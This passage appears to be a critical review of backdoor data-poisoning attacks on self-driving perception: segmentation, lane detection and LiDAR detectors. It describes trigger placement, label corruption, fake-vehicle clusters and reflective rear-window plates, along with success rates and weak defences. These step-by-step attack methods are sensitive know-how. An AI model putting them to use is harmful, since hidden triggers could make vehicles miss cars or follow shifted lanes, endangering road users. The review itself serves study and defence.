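Random pixel relabelling keeps the random placement but corrupts more of the annotation. After relabelling the cars as road, the attacker picks 50,000 other pixels, almost a tenth of the image, and gives each a random class already present in that image. Lan and colleagues say that this forces the network to use more context. Abbasi and colleagues object that Lan and colleagues don't explain why. A plausible explanation is that nothing near a randomly relabelled pixel predicts its label, but the network can still reduce its error by learning which classes occur in the whole image, which requires information from far away. In an ablation consistent with this explanation, drawing the random labels from all classes in the dataset worked less well, and using one fixed class made the attack weaker than the baseline.

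The table shows the success rate (in percent) on DeepLabV3 for different distances, in pixels, between the trigger and the nearest car in the test images.

| Images poisoned | Method | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Baseline | 27.7 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| | Nearest-neighbour placement | 54.9 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| | Random pixel relabelling | 66.9 | 68.7 | 67.2 | 65.2 |
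| 5% | Baseline | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| | Nearest-neighbour placement | 82.5 | 57.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| | Random pixel relabelling | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| 15% | Baseline | 82.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| | Nearest-neighbour placement | 94.6 | 82.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| | Random pixel relabelling | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 94.3 |

An unpoisoned network labelled 0.13% of car pixels as road. Mean IoU on clean images was 73.6 without poisoning and at least 72.4 with it. Accuracy on the other pixels fell by less than a point.

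All these results come from the same architecture, so the receptive field alone doesn't determine how far a trigger reaches. With 5% of the images poisoned, success at 120 to 150 pixels was 46% or 91%, depending only on how the attacker prepared the data. Training with triggers close to cars teaches the network to respond to them there. When Lan and colleagues combined both methods, success was 94% at close range but again only 46% at the longest distance, which suggests that the network learns the nearby cue first, leaving little training pressure to learn the distant one.

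The attack's success also seems to depend on the network. With 3% of the images poisoned, the baseline attack succeeded on 76% of car pixels with SegFormer, a transformer, compared with 43% for both DeepLabV3 and PSPNet. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's global context. The gap nearly closed at 20% poisoning, where the attack's success rate was between 90% and 96% on all three networks.

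An appendix also breaks down the results for PSPNet and SegFormer by distance, but those figures are of little use as evidence because they agree more exactly than separate measurements probably would. With 1% of the images poisoned, success falls with distance in the same proportions on all three networks. For example, the success of nearest-neighbour placement at 120 to 150 pixels is 17.2% of its close-range level on each network.

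The trigger also has to be large enough for the model to learn. In a test with 10% poisoning, a 55-pixel trigger succeeded on 73% of car pixels, a 30-pixel trigger on 14% and a 15-pixel trigger on less than 1%.

For a physical test, Lan and colleagues printed the picture on a sheet 84 centimetres square, placed it on roads, trees and posts, and took 265 frames from their videos. The baseline succeeded on 60% of car pixels, while nearest-neighbour placement and random relabelling each succeeded on 64%. In the digital test at the same poisoning rate, the figures were 72%, 87% and 95%, so most of the advantage of the two improved methods disappeared outdoors. The reference labels came from an unpoisoned network, so the test measures disagreement with that network rather than with hand-made annotations.

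### A motorcycle as trigger

A cartoon on a street sign stands out, both to people and to software. Abbasi and colleagues therefore cut a real object, such as a motorcycle, out of one image in the dataset and paste it into others along with its correct label. They also make the false labels fit their surroundings better. Their idea is that relabelling a rider as road contradicts what the network has learned about where roads occur, and that this makes the attack harder. ConSeg works in four steps:

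1. Paste the motorcycle into an image that contains the victim class, in a region that belongs to a single class.
2. Relabel the victim, for example from "rider" to "road".
3. Count which classes most often appear in the same images as the target class. For road in Cityscapes, the top five are background, sidewalk, car, person and terrain.
4. Pick four random pixels inside the victim for each of these classes and give them that label.

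The last step changes only 20 pixels per image, compared with 50,000 in random pixel relabelling, but it raised the attack's success rate on every network tested in a controlled comparison. Using one to three co-occurring classes made little difference, and the success rate rose when a fourth and fifth were added.

Abbasi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images in three datasets and tested six networks on each. Averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset and network, ConSeg succeeded on 97.8% of victim pixels, the Influencer attack on 94.1% and the attack by Li and colleagues on 83.5%. ConSeg's lead over the Influencer attack comes mostly from the BDD100K driving images, and the two are about equal on Cityscapes.

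These numbers need some caution because the images measured only 256 × 256 pixels and the networks performed poorly even on clean images. Clean mean IoU on Cityscapes was between 37 and 47 for ConSeg, while Lan and colleagues' networks scored above 72.

Other motorcycles, including some from a different dataset, worked about as well as the original trigger (94.1% to 94.5%, compared with 94.5%). This makes the attack more practical, but a "rider" in Cityscapes is someone on a bicycle or motorcycle, so an ordinary motorcyclist's own vehicle can act as the trigger. A backdoored network might therefore fail to see many motorcyclists in normal traffic. The paper's measures would hardly show this, because riders are one class among many and cover few pixels.

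Abbasi and colleagues also moved the motorcycle up to 293 pixels from its training position, and the attack's success rate stayed above 94%. They note that few test images had room for the trigger in some of these positions, and in one position only two did. This distance is not comparable with Lan and colleagues' because it is measured from the trigger's training position, not from the victim.

### Six attacks on newer networks

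These attacks all relabel objects, mostly as background. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out a wider range of goals and tested them with a method called BadSeg. (The lead author is not one of the Zhangs behind the LiDAR attack and Detector Collapse.) Labeling cars as people corresponds to a misclassification attack on a detector, labeling cars as road to a disappearance attack, and labeling road as cars to an appearance attack. Labeling sidewalk as road has no counterpart in object detection, and a car may then treat the sidewalk as drivable.

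Two more attacks are selective. An instance-level attack changes the model's output only for the car that carries the trigger. A conditional attack works only if the car with the trigger also has another property, such as being red, the one used in the experiments.

The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or weights, but can train a surrogate model on similar data. BadSeg uses the surrogate to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity from short lists of options. Gradient descent can't choose from a list directly, so BadSeg starts with a weighted mixture of the options. For example, if an opacity of 0.4 has a weight of 0.7 and an opacity of 0.6 has a weight of 0.3, it tries an opacity of 0.46. It then shifts the weight onto a single option. The attacker can also use the surrogate to find which classes have similar internal features. Car and road are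 the second-closest pair, which makes it relatively easy to get the victim model to label cars as road.

The main tests used BDD100K with 20% of the images poisoned. The table gives success rates in percent. ViT-B and Swin-T are transformers, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 | ViT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 93.5 | 90.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
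| Car to road | 94.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 |
| Road to car | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Sidewalk to road | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| One chosen car to road | 90.8 | – | – | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| Red cars with the trigger to road | 92.0 | – | – | 90.7 | 92.2 |

As with detectors, inventing objects was easiest. With 5% of the images poisoned, success on ConvNeXt-T was still between 85% and 93%.

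Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as small, which is true for ConvNeXt-T but not for three of the four attacks listed for PSPNet. ConvNeXt-T's clean mean IoU fell from 63.2 to no lower than 62.6. In those three attacks, PSPNet's fell from 58.9 to between 49.1 and 50.5, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would notice.

The results also depend heavily on the victim class. Under the attack, ConvNeXt-T classified 94% of car pixels as road, but only 75% of pedestrian pixels, 41% of rider pixels and 1% of train pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on trains to their rarity in the data. The result for riders is far below ConSeg's on Cityscapes, perhaps because ConSeg suits riders much better or because the data and networks differ.

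Optimising the trigger's shape seems to have made little difference to the car-to-road attack. All four shapes succeeded on 92% to 95% of pixels, and a logo did slightly better than the circle the optimiser chose. Position mattered much more. The trigger normally sits in the centre of the car, and when Zhang and colleagues moved it off the car, success fell from 94% to 70%. In their rerun of the Influencer attack, which always keeps the trigger off the car, success reached 83%. They conclude that BadSeg outperforms Influencer, but these figures suggest that Influencer works better for an attacker who can't touch the target vehicle. The attack that turns cars into people was less sensitive to position, with 90% success when the trigger was off the car.

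Lan and colleagues found a transformer easier to attack, but here ViT-B, which compares all parts of the image with each other, was slightly harder to attack than Swin-T, which first compares parts within local windows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that global attention can dilute the signal from a small trigger. The findings may be compatible, because a wide receptive field helps the attack when the trigger is far from the victim, but the triggers in these car attacks were on the car itself, where a local view is enough. Neither study varied the receptive field while keeping the rest of the network the same, so its effect remains an inference.

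BadSeg also worked on a small version of SAM 2, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM 2 returns its outline without naming a class. There are no class labels to change, so the attacker edits the outlines in the training data. Attacks that distorted, erased or invented outlines all succeeded at rates of about 91%. The test images showed chemistry equipment, so the results are weak evidence about driving. Zhang and colleagues discussed putting printed triggers on parked cars and road surfaces but did not test this.

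### How well existing defences transfer

Nearly all backdoor defences were designed for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues adapted six of them to segmentation, and none was reliable.

Further training on clean data helped most. With a tenth of the clean training images, it reduced the car-to-road attack's success rate from 94% to 53%, but with 1% it had almost no effect. In Lan and colleagues' tests, training on a tenth of the clean images reduced the baseline attack's success rate from 93% to 8%, but nearest-neighbour placement still succeeded on 55% of car pixels and random relabelling on 29%. ConSeg's success rate stayed above 80% even with 20% clean data.

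Pruning, which removes the filters that are least active on clean images, had almost no effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Lan and colleagues pruned more heavily, removing 30 of 256 channels. This lowered the baseline attack's success rate from 93% to 84%, but it lowered mean IoU on clean images more, from 73 to 58.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for samples whose error falls unusually fast, left the car-to-road attack's success rate at 78% and lowered clean accuracy. In segmentation, most pixels in a poisoned image still have correct labels, so its total error is close to that of a clean image. The many unaffected pixels probably also mask the attack from the three methods that try to recognise triggered images. STRIP disturbs the input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously stable, but its score, averaged over a whole image, was no better than guessing. TeCo and Beatrix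 did only slightly better on most attacks.

Visible triggers are easier to catch by other means. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the frequency patterns in images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 at separating images with the Hello Kitty trigger from clean ones, but only 0.55 on ConSeg's images.

The attackers ran all these tests themselves and had no segmentation-specific defence to test against. The tests also start after the poisoned data has been accepted, although every segmentation attack described here leaves visible errors in the annotations. Abbasi and colleagues suggest checking the label maps against the images before training. A developer with a trusted network could automate part of this check by flagging images where the network predicts a car but the annotation marks road.

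### Moving the lane

Some lane detectors are segmentation networks that mark the pixels of each lane line. Others adjust template lines, much as a box detector adjusts its anchors. Both kinds output a list of lane lines, each with a series of points and a flag for whether the line exists. The vehicle may steer by these points, so an attacker can cause harm by shifting them, without hiding a line.

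*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection and included tests on real vehicles. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used shapeless patches resembling mud, which still work when the viewing angle changes. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DBALD, a method that makes the triggers look more natural and places them more carefully.

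The attacker has the training data and knows which architecture the victim will use. A separately trained copy of that network shows where the output is most sensitive to changes in the image. For each pixel $(i,j)$, DBALD adds up the size of the loss gradient over the colour channels $k$:

$$M(i,j)=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right| .$$

The attack compares 100 to 400 positions on the road and chooses the one with the highest values. An image-generating model then paints a patch of mud or a traffic cone into a 40 × 40 pixel square there, while two extra loss terms keep the lane markings and nearby vehicles intact. Finally, the attacker deletes the lanes from the annotation, rotates them by 9 degrees, or shifts every point 60 pixels sideways.

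Liao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images and tested four lane detectors. They measured the success of deletion by the share of lanes that disappeared, and the success of rotation and shift by the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's target. On CULane, which has crowded city scenes, the success rates were 66% to 82% for deletion, 65% to 73% for rotation and 68% to 77% for the shift. On the highway images of TuSimple, the shift succeeded 72% to 94% of the time. The poisoned networks' clean accuracy on CULane was only 69% to 82%, so some of the attacks come close to the best score possible. The triggers changed an unpoisoned network's accuracy by less than a point.

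Liao and colleagues chose the 60-pixel shift as a setting. They didn't measure it on a road, and they give no figure in metres. The distance it represents depends on how far ahead a point lies. If a lane 3.5 metres wide spans 700 pixels just in front of the car, 60 pixels are 0.3 metres. Further ahead, where the same lane spans 100 pixels, 60 pixels are 2.1 metres. A constant shift in the image therefore looks like a lane that veers off to one side. How far a vehicle would follow it depends on the steering software, which the experiment didn't include.

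A physical test used photographs of two kinds of traffic cone, taken on closed roads by day and by night. The shift had a 57% success rate over 100 images. Cones of different shapes and colours worked, which helps an attacker but also means that ordinary roadworks might activate the backdoor.

Placing the mud carefully, rather than at random on the road, raised the shift attack's success rate on one detector from 69% to 74%. Poisoning only 1% of the images was enough for the shift to succeed at rates of 64% and 68% on the two detectors tested.

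### LiDAR segmentation

Some vehicles also segment LiDAR data, assigning a class to each point in the cloud. An attacker can relabel a car's points as road as easily as its pixels, but can't directly reuse an image trigger, because a small or distant object returns few points.

Very little research exists on backdoors in LiDAR segmentation. Liao and colleagues cite one attack, by Li, Wen and Cheng (2023), on LiDAR segmentation for autonomous driving. The point-cloud backdoors in Kim and Kaur's survey target other tasks. Several fool classifiers that identify a single object from its points, for example by rotating the object instead of adding anything to it. The rest target detectors, including ones that combine LiDAR with a camera. The camera results don't show how far a LiDAR trigger could be from its victim, because that would depend on how a point-cloud network gathers context across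 large empty spaces, which no camera experiment tests.

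## LiDAR triggers that hide or shrink a vehicle

A printed pattern that works as a camera trigger may hardly show up in LiDAR data, because the sensor doesn't record colours. Kim and Kaur point out that when a pulse doesn't return because a surface absorbed it or let it through, the sensor treats the space as empty. A LiDAR trigger therefore has to be an object that adds points, or a material that reflects pulses differently from the surface behind it.

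Both kinds of trigger lose points quickly with distance. If a sensor takes a reading every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a ball 0.8 metres across returns about 50 points at 20 metres and about 13 at 40 metres. A ball half as wide returns about 13 points at 20 metres and 3 at 40.

The first point-cloud backdoors, in 2021, targeted single-object classifiers. In *A Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang and colleagues (2021) added a small cluster of points to the training objects. With the rotation trigger mentioned earlier, a classifier mistakes a slightly tilted car for a plant. These attacks were digital, and the classifiers didn't have to find the object in a street scene.

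### An object on the roof

Zhang and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor in a LiDAR detector. Their attacker wants an automated vehicle to fail to detect the car in front and crash into it, for example to commit insurance fraud. The trigger is an everyday object on that car's roof. To poison the training scans, the attacker adds the object's points to some of the cars and deletes those cars' bounding boxes. The roof is a good place because the sensor has a clear view of it and the detector can more easily associate a nearby trigger with the car.

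A roof is large, though, and a LiDAR detector relies on the geometry of the points, so the exact position matters. The attacker looks for the position with a surrogate model that has the same architecture as the victim's detector:

1. Take a clean scan and record the surrogate's internal features for the region around the car, averaged into one list of numbers.
2. Simulate where the laser beams would hit the object at some position on the roof, add those points, and record the features again.
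3. Measure the distance between the two lists.
4. Move the object in the direction that increases this distance, summed over many scans, without leaving the roof.

As a formula, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\tau_c}\ \sum_{x\in S_t} D\big(f(x),\,f(x-v+v')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(\tau_c,v_c)<\varepsilon ,$$

where $\tau_c$ is the centre of the trigger, $v_c$ is the centre of the car, $v$ is the car's points and $v'$ is the same points with the trigger added. $S_t$ is a set of the attacker's clean scans, $f$ extracts the car's features, and $D$ and $d$ are ordinary distances. Summing over many scans favours a position that works in different surroundings.

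Step 4 needs a gradient, and many detectors don't provide one. PIXOR, the detector in most of these experiments, turns the scan into a grid seen from above and marks each cell 1 if it contains a point and 0 if it doesn't. When the trigger moves slightly, each cell either keeps its value or switches between 0 and 1, so there is no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace this switch with a smooth approximation during the search.

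PIXOR's training set combined the poisoned scans with 3,187 clean ones from KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes recorded from a car. A 14% poisoning rate means about 520 poisoned scans, each with the trigger on two thirds of its cars. The test used 100 other scans with a simulated ball on every car. The success rate is the share of these cars that the detector missed.

| Radius of the ball | Success, chosen position (%) | Success, random position (%) | Loss of clean recall, chosen position (points) |
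|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 71 | 53 | 2 |
| 0.3 m | 85 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.4 m | 92 | 74 | 7 |

Choosing the ball's position raised the attack's success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points. The placement doesn't have to be exact, since moving the ball by up to 0.3 metres in the test made little difference. The largest ball made the detector miss noticeably more ordinary cars.

The success rate includes cars that the detector would have missed without any trigger. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often an unpoisoned PIXOR misses a car with a ball on its roof, which matters for any trigger optimised on a clean surrogate. With the 0.4-metre ball, the success rate was a little over 50% when 2% of the scans were poisoned, over 70% at 6%, and 92% at 14%. The ball was the same each time, so the increase must come from the poison, but it is less clear how much of the success at 2% comes from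 the backdoor.

The size of the test ball mattered more than whether it matched the training ball. A detector trained on the 0.3-metre ball missed 94% of cars carrying the 0.4-metre one, while a detector trained on the 0.4-metre ball missed only 69% of cars carrying the 0.3-metre one. A larger ball produces more LiDAR points to trigger the backdoor, but it also changes the car's outline more, which could confuse a clean detector as well.

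Zhang and colleagues also compared shapes. Balls and upright cylinders were largely interchangeable, with success rates of 80% to 92%, while a cube succeeded only 39% to 68% of the time, even when the detector had trained on cubes. But the cube was also smaller, with sides of 0.4 metres, while the ball was 0.8 metres across and the cylinder 0.8 metres high and wide. Seen face-on, the cube covers about a third of the ball's area. The experiment is therefore mostly another test of size and doesn't show that boxes make poor triggers.

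To see what the detector had learned, they computed how filling each grid cell would change PIXOR's confidence in one car. The cells under the trigger had strongly negative values, meaning that an object there lowered the confidence. This is consistent with PIXOR having learned to associate the trigger with lower confidence, although they don't show the same values for an unpoisoned detector.

The basic attack also worked on PointPillars and VoxelNet, with success rates of 83% and 63%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VoxelNet was more resistant because its training randomly varies the scans, which teaches it more robust features of a car. In all of these tests, the attacker is assumed to know the victim's architecture, for instance from an open-source driving platform or an employee. None of them shows how well the attack works when the surrogate has a different architecture.

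### Fake vehicles to hide the missing boxes

Zhang and colleagues developed a second version in which every real car keeps its box, because cars without boxes look suspicious. The attacker adds clusters of points that look nothing like cars to a person but produce features similar to a car's inside the detector, then attaches the trigger to these clusters. The clusters have no boxes, so the detector learns to treat an object with car-like features and the trigger as background.

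To make such a cluster $v_f$, the attacker starts with the points $v$ of a real car and shifts them to solve

$$\min_{v_f}\ D\big(f(x),\,f(x-v+v_f)\big)-\lambda\,d_v(v,v_f).$$

The first term keeps the fake car's features close to those of the real car, the second rewards a different appearance, and the weight λ balances the two. To measure the difference in appearance, the attacker divides the space around each cluster into cells and compares which cells are occupied. If the real and fake cars each fill 40 cells and share 10, they differ in 60 cells, and $d_v$ is √60, or about 7.7. The attacker then finds a part of the scan with a similar density of points, such as a patch of bushes, and replaces the points there with the fake car.

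The success rate was 63% with one fake car for each real car in a poisoned scan, 70% with two and 75% with three, compared with 92% for the basic attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to small feature differences between the fake and real cars. A network can also use those differences to recognise the fakes as background without learning anything about the trigger.

This version is a clean-label attack because it adds points without changing any annotations, although Parsons and Li list the method as dirty-label. They also list it as black-box, meaning that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's detector, but Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker knows something about the detector's architecture.

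To test whether people would notice the fakes, Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 participants online and asked them to mark all the vehicles in 50 poisoned scans. The scans contained 213 fake vehicles, and ten people viewed each scan. They marked the fakes as vehicles only 13.5% of the time. But the scans averaged about four fakes each, so if people noticed each one independently, a single viewer would mark at least one in almost half the scans. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many real cars the participants found. Untrained people may miss many of those too, and a professional annotator would probably do better.

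Software might find the fakes more easily than people do. Real LiDAR points lie along the sensor's laser beams, and shifting each point separately can move it off its beam. Three copies of the same fake vehicle also leave a repeated shape in the scan. Zhang and colleagues did not test a software check for either sign.

### The same attack on a real car

Zhang and colleagues then drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards a black Honda from behind and from both sides, closing from 30 metres to 5. They had trained one pair of detectors with a simulated roof bag as the trigger and another pair with a simulated ball. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the Honda.

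| Object on the roof | Frames | Basic attack (%) | Fake-vehicle attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof bag, as in training | 187 | 96 | 94 |
| Roof bag, moved 0.1 m | 427 | 92 | 89 |
| Roof bag, Honda moving | 256 | 95 | 93 |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76 | 68 |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76 | 65 |
| Exercise ball, as in training | 130 | 97 | 89 |
| Exercise ball, moved 0.3 m | 152 | 90 | – |
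| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92 | 90 |

Physical triggers usually do worse than digital ones, but these did slightly better, probably because the Honda was close and in full view, whereas many cars in KITTI are far away or partly hidden. The roof bag was also large, at 1.1 by 0.8 by 0.5 metres. Without a trigger, the backdoored detectors still found the Honda most of the time, though their recall was 6 or 7 points lower than an unpoisoned detector's.

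This is much better physical evidence than the single photograph in BadNets, and the passing car was still detected when the Honda was not. But the frames come from short drives towards one target car with one sensor, so neighbouring frames are similar. The test also covers only a short range. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 30 metres in about a second, so the test doesn't show whether the trigger works at the distance where a fast vehicle would have to start braking.

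Kim and Kaur object that such large triggers change a car's appearance so much that the attack is unrealistic. That seems right for an exercise ball, but roof bags are common. The bigger problem for the attacker may be that everyday objects such as holiday luggage could set off the backdoor before the attacker intends, as with the umbrella trigger. A cardboard box and a suitcase each activated the backdoor in 76% of frames, although neither was the training trigger.

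A developer can weaken the attack by adding scans of correctly annotated cars with roof loads to the training data. When Zhang and colleagues added as many of these scans as there were poisoned ones, using balls, cylinders and boxes of random sizes as loads, the attack's success rate with the roof bag fell from 94% to 77%. With only boxes, in three sizes, it fell to 72%. These reductions are modest given that the labels in the added scans directly contradict those in the poisoned ones, perhaps because few of the loads were similar enough to the bag in size and position.

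### Making the trigger smaller

A smaller trigger would be easier to hide but returns fewer points. In *BadLiDet*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2023) made small changes directly to the raw point cloud. Parsons and Li describe the attack as independent of the trigger's shape and the detector's architecture, with high success rates on several detectors, though it is still a dirty-label attack. However, a small change to a data file may not correspond to an object someone could attach to a car. Later critics argue that BadLiDet's hand-designed clusters of points would return too few laser pulses to work reliably at different angles and distances.

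*MOBA* (Material-Oriented Backdoor Attack), by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026), uses a better trigger material instead of a bigger object. The trigger is a flat plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres, disguised as a sticker in a car's rear window. Glass returns few laser pulses, so a reflective plate there produces a dense group of points in an area that is normally almost empty.

The attacker adds a simulated plate to the training scans and either deletes the car's box or changes its size. The attacker doesn't need access to the training run or knowledge of the detector, but does need to know the laser's wavelength, because a material's reflectance depends on it. Most of the experiments shrink the box. Halving the length of a 4-metre box while keeping its centre fixed moves its rear edge forward by a metre, so a vehicle behind the car overestimates the gap by a metre.

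### Choosing and simulating the surface

A surface can reflect a laser pulse in two ways. A mirror-like (specular) surface sends most of the light off in one direction, so the sensor gets a strong signal only when it faces the surface almost squarely. A rough (diffuse) surface scatters the light widely, and some of it comes back from almost any angle. Chaturvedi and colleagues rate each material with a weighted sum of the two,

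$$0.2\,R_{\text{specular}}+0.8\,R_{\text{diffuse}},$$

which favours diffuse reflection. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb, since the two effects don't simply add up. Titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, came first with 0.26, ahead of aluminium (0.21), copper (0.20) and paper (0.17).

The attacker must also give each simulated point a realistic intensity. For this, Chaturvedi and colleagues use the Oren–Nayar model, a standard formula for light scattered by a rough surface:

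$$R_{\text{diffuse}}=\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A+B\,\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big),$$

$$A=1-\frac{\sigma^2}{2(\sigma^2+0.33)},\qquad B=\frac{0.45\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.09}.$$

Here ρ is the share of light that the material scatters, and σ is the material's roughness. The incoming and outgoing rays each make an angle with the line perpendicular to the surface, and α is the larger of these angles and β the smaller. Δφ is the angle between the two rays, measured around that line.

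The attacker doesn't know these angles for every training scan, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replace them with averages:

1. They assume that every value of Δφ is equally likely. The average of $\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)$ over a full circle is 1/π.
2. They assume that the light arrives and leaves at the same angle θ, so $\sin\alpha\tan\beta$ becomes $\sin^2\theta/\cos\theta$.
3. They average this over all directions above the surface, with the usual weight of $\sin\theta\cos\theta$. The weighted integral is $\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin^3\theta\,d\theta=2/3$, the weights add up to 1/2, and the average is therefore 4/3.

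Multiplying the two averages gives

$$R_{\text{diffuse}}\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\Big).$$

For titanium dioxide, they use ρ = 0.95 and σ = 0.70. That makes A = 0.70 and B = 0.38, so the formula gives a reflectance of 0.26. Their values for paper give 0.20, and those for aluminium give 0.03.

The first averaging step doesn't suit a LiDAR sensor. The sensor's laser and receiver are next to each other, so the light it measures returns along almost the same path. This means Δφ is close to zero, and its cosine is close to 1 instead of averaging 1/π. With that correction, the last term becomes 4B/3 and the reflectance of titanium dioxide rises to 0.37. The published formula therefore makes the simulated plate too dim by almost a third. The formula also no longer contains an angle or distance, so it gives every point on the plate the same intensity in every scan.

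The number of points does change with distance. For a plate of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $d$, the simulation uses a grid of $n_y$ by $n_z$ points, with

$$n_y=\max\Big(m,\frac{s\,w}{d}\Big),\qquad n_z=\max\Big(m,\frac{s\,h}{d}\Big),$$

where $s$ depends on how finely the sensor scans and $m$ is a minimum. Suppose that $s$ is 500, $m$ is 3 and the plate is 0.3 metres wide and 0.2 high. At 10 metres it gets 15 × 10 = 150 points, and at 25 metres 6 × 4 = 24. At 50 metres the rule would give 3 × 2 = 6, but the minimum raises this to 9. Beyond that, the simulated plate keeps its 9 points while a real one would continue to lose them, so the training data overstate how visible a distant trigger is.

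### MOBA's results and what they rest on

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained their detectors on KITTI with 15% of the data poisoned and tested them on real plates, using about 500 frames they had recorded with a LiDAR sensor and a camera. The table shows the results of the shrinking attack, in percentages, on three LiDAR detectors, including SECOND, which uses voxels and skips empty space to save time. "Roof-object method" is their rerun of Zhang and colleagues' attack.

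| Detector | Attack | Success rate | mAP on triggered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | BadLiDet | 49.72 | 71.56 |
| | Roof-object method | 43.28 | 74.58 |
| | MOBA without intensity model | 84.35 | 19.83 |
| | MOBA without distance scaling | 79.59 | 30.86 |
| | MOBA | 93.87 | 9.45 |
| SECOND | BadLiDet | 40.17 | 78.11 |
| | Roof-object method | 34.29 | 86.83 |
| | MOBA without intensity model | 57.14 | 10.55 |
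| | MOBA without distance scaling | 79.59 | 0.01 |
| | MOBA | 94.00 | 0.82 |
| PointPillars | BadLiDet | 46.17 | 71.38 |
| | Roof-object method | 39.51 | 75.75 |
| | MOBA without intensity model | 53.06 | 0.20 |
| | MOBA without distance scaling | 85.68 | 12.01 |
| | MOBA | 90.23 | 7.07 |

MOBA succeeded 90% to 94% of the time, and 95.91% of the time on MVX-Net, which also uses camera images. The poisoned detectors' mAP on clean data was about 90, but Chaturvedi and colleagues don't report this figure for unpoisoned detectors. On VoxelNet, poisoning 5% of the data gave a 70% success rate, and poisoning 10% gave 90%. Deleting the box worked slightly better than shrinking it, at 95.33%, although the paper calls disappearance the harder goal.

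The rates seem to come from far fewer than 500 cases. Many are multiples of 1/49, such as 93.87% (46/49) and 79.59% (39/49). A breakdown by viewing angle gives 91.67% from the left, 88.88% from straight behind and 96.42% from the right, which match 11/12, 8/9 and 27/28. Those counts add up to 46 out of 49. If that is the real sample, the 95% confidence interval for VoxelNet's rate runs from about 83% to 98%, and it would be wider if the frames resemble one another. MOBA's success rate is clearly high, but differences of a few points between versions are weak evidence that one works better than another.

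The comparison with earlier attacks is not a fair test of them. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave both rivals MOBA's small plate and scored them on shrinking boxes. Zhang and colleagues had designed their method for a large object on the roof and for deleted boxes, and in their own road test it succeeded in 96% of frames with the roof bag. The rerun shows that their method works poorly with a small plate, which is a useful finding but a narrower one. (The text of the paper also mixes up the two rivals and presents the VoxelNet figures as averages. From the table, the averages are 45% for BadLiDet and 39% for the roof-object method.)

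The definition of success is also unclear. Chaturvedi and colleagues define the rate for shrinking attacks as the proportion by which the boxes get smaller, but rates in multiples of 1/49 look like counts of frames or cars. Neither reading fits the mAP figures well. With PointPillars, BadLiDet and MOBA without its intensity model have similar success rates, 46% and 53%, but their mAP scores are 71.38 and 0.20. With SECOND, the roof-object method has a reported success rate of 34%, although mAP stayed at 86.83, close to the clean score. Some of the reported successes may be ordinary errors in box size, which are likely when a detector trained on KITTI processes data from another sensor.

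The tests with different materials point the same way. Chaturvedi and colleagues made similar-looking plates from other materials and got these success rates, apparently on MVX-Net:

| Plate | Success rate (%) | Material score |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 95.91 | 0.26 |
| Copper | 78.43 | 0.20 |
| Paper, copper-coloured | 50.98 | 0.17 |
| Paper, aluminium-coloured | 49.01 | 0.17 |
| Paper, white | 46.05 | 0.17 |
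| Aluminium | 37.25 | 0.21 |

The attack is counted as successful about half the time even with paper plates. Either the backdoor responds to any flat object in the rear window, or about half the predicted boxes are too small regardless of what is there. Testing an unpoisoned detector on the same frames, or the poisoned one on the same car without a plate, would distinguish these explanations, but the study reports neither test. In either case, titanium dioxide outperforms paper by about 45 to 50 percentage points, a gap too large to be chance even with only 50 cases.

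But the material score doesn't predict the results well. Aluminium has the second-highest score but did worse than paper. Its mirror-like surface may have reflected the laser away from the sensor, which would mean the score gives too much weight to specular reflection. However, copper has almost the same calculated reflectance as aluminium and succeeded twice as often, so something else must have differed between the plates or the recordings.

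The evidence for the reflectance formula is weaker still. On MVX-Net, Chaturvedi and colleagues compared four ways of setting the simulated points' intensity in training. The success rate was 95.91% with their formula, 91.83% with random values, 81.63% with no intensity and 79.59% with a fixed value of 0.5. If there were 49 cases, the formula beat random values by only two. Its lead over the fixed value is larger, but the formula also produces a single number for each material, so 0.5 may simply have been a poor choice of constant.

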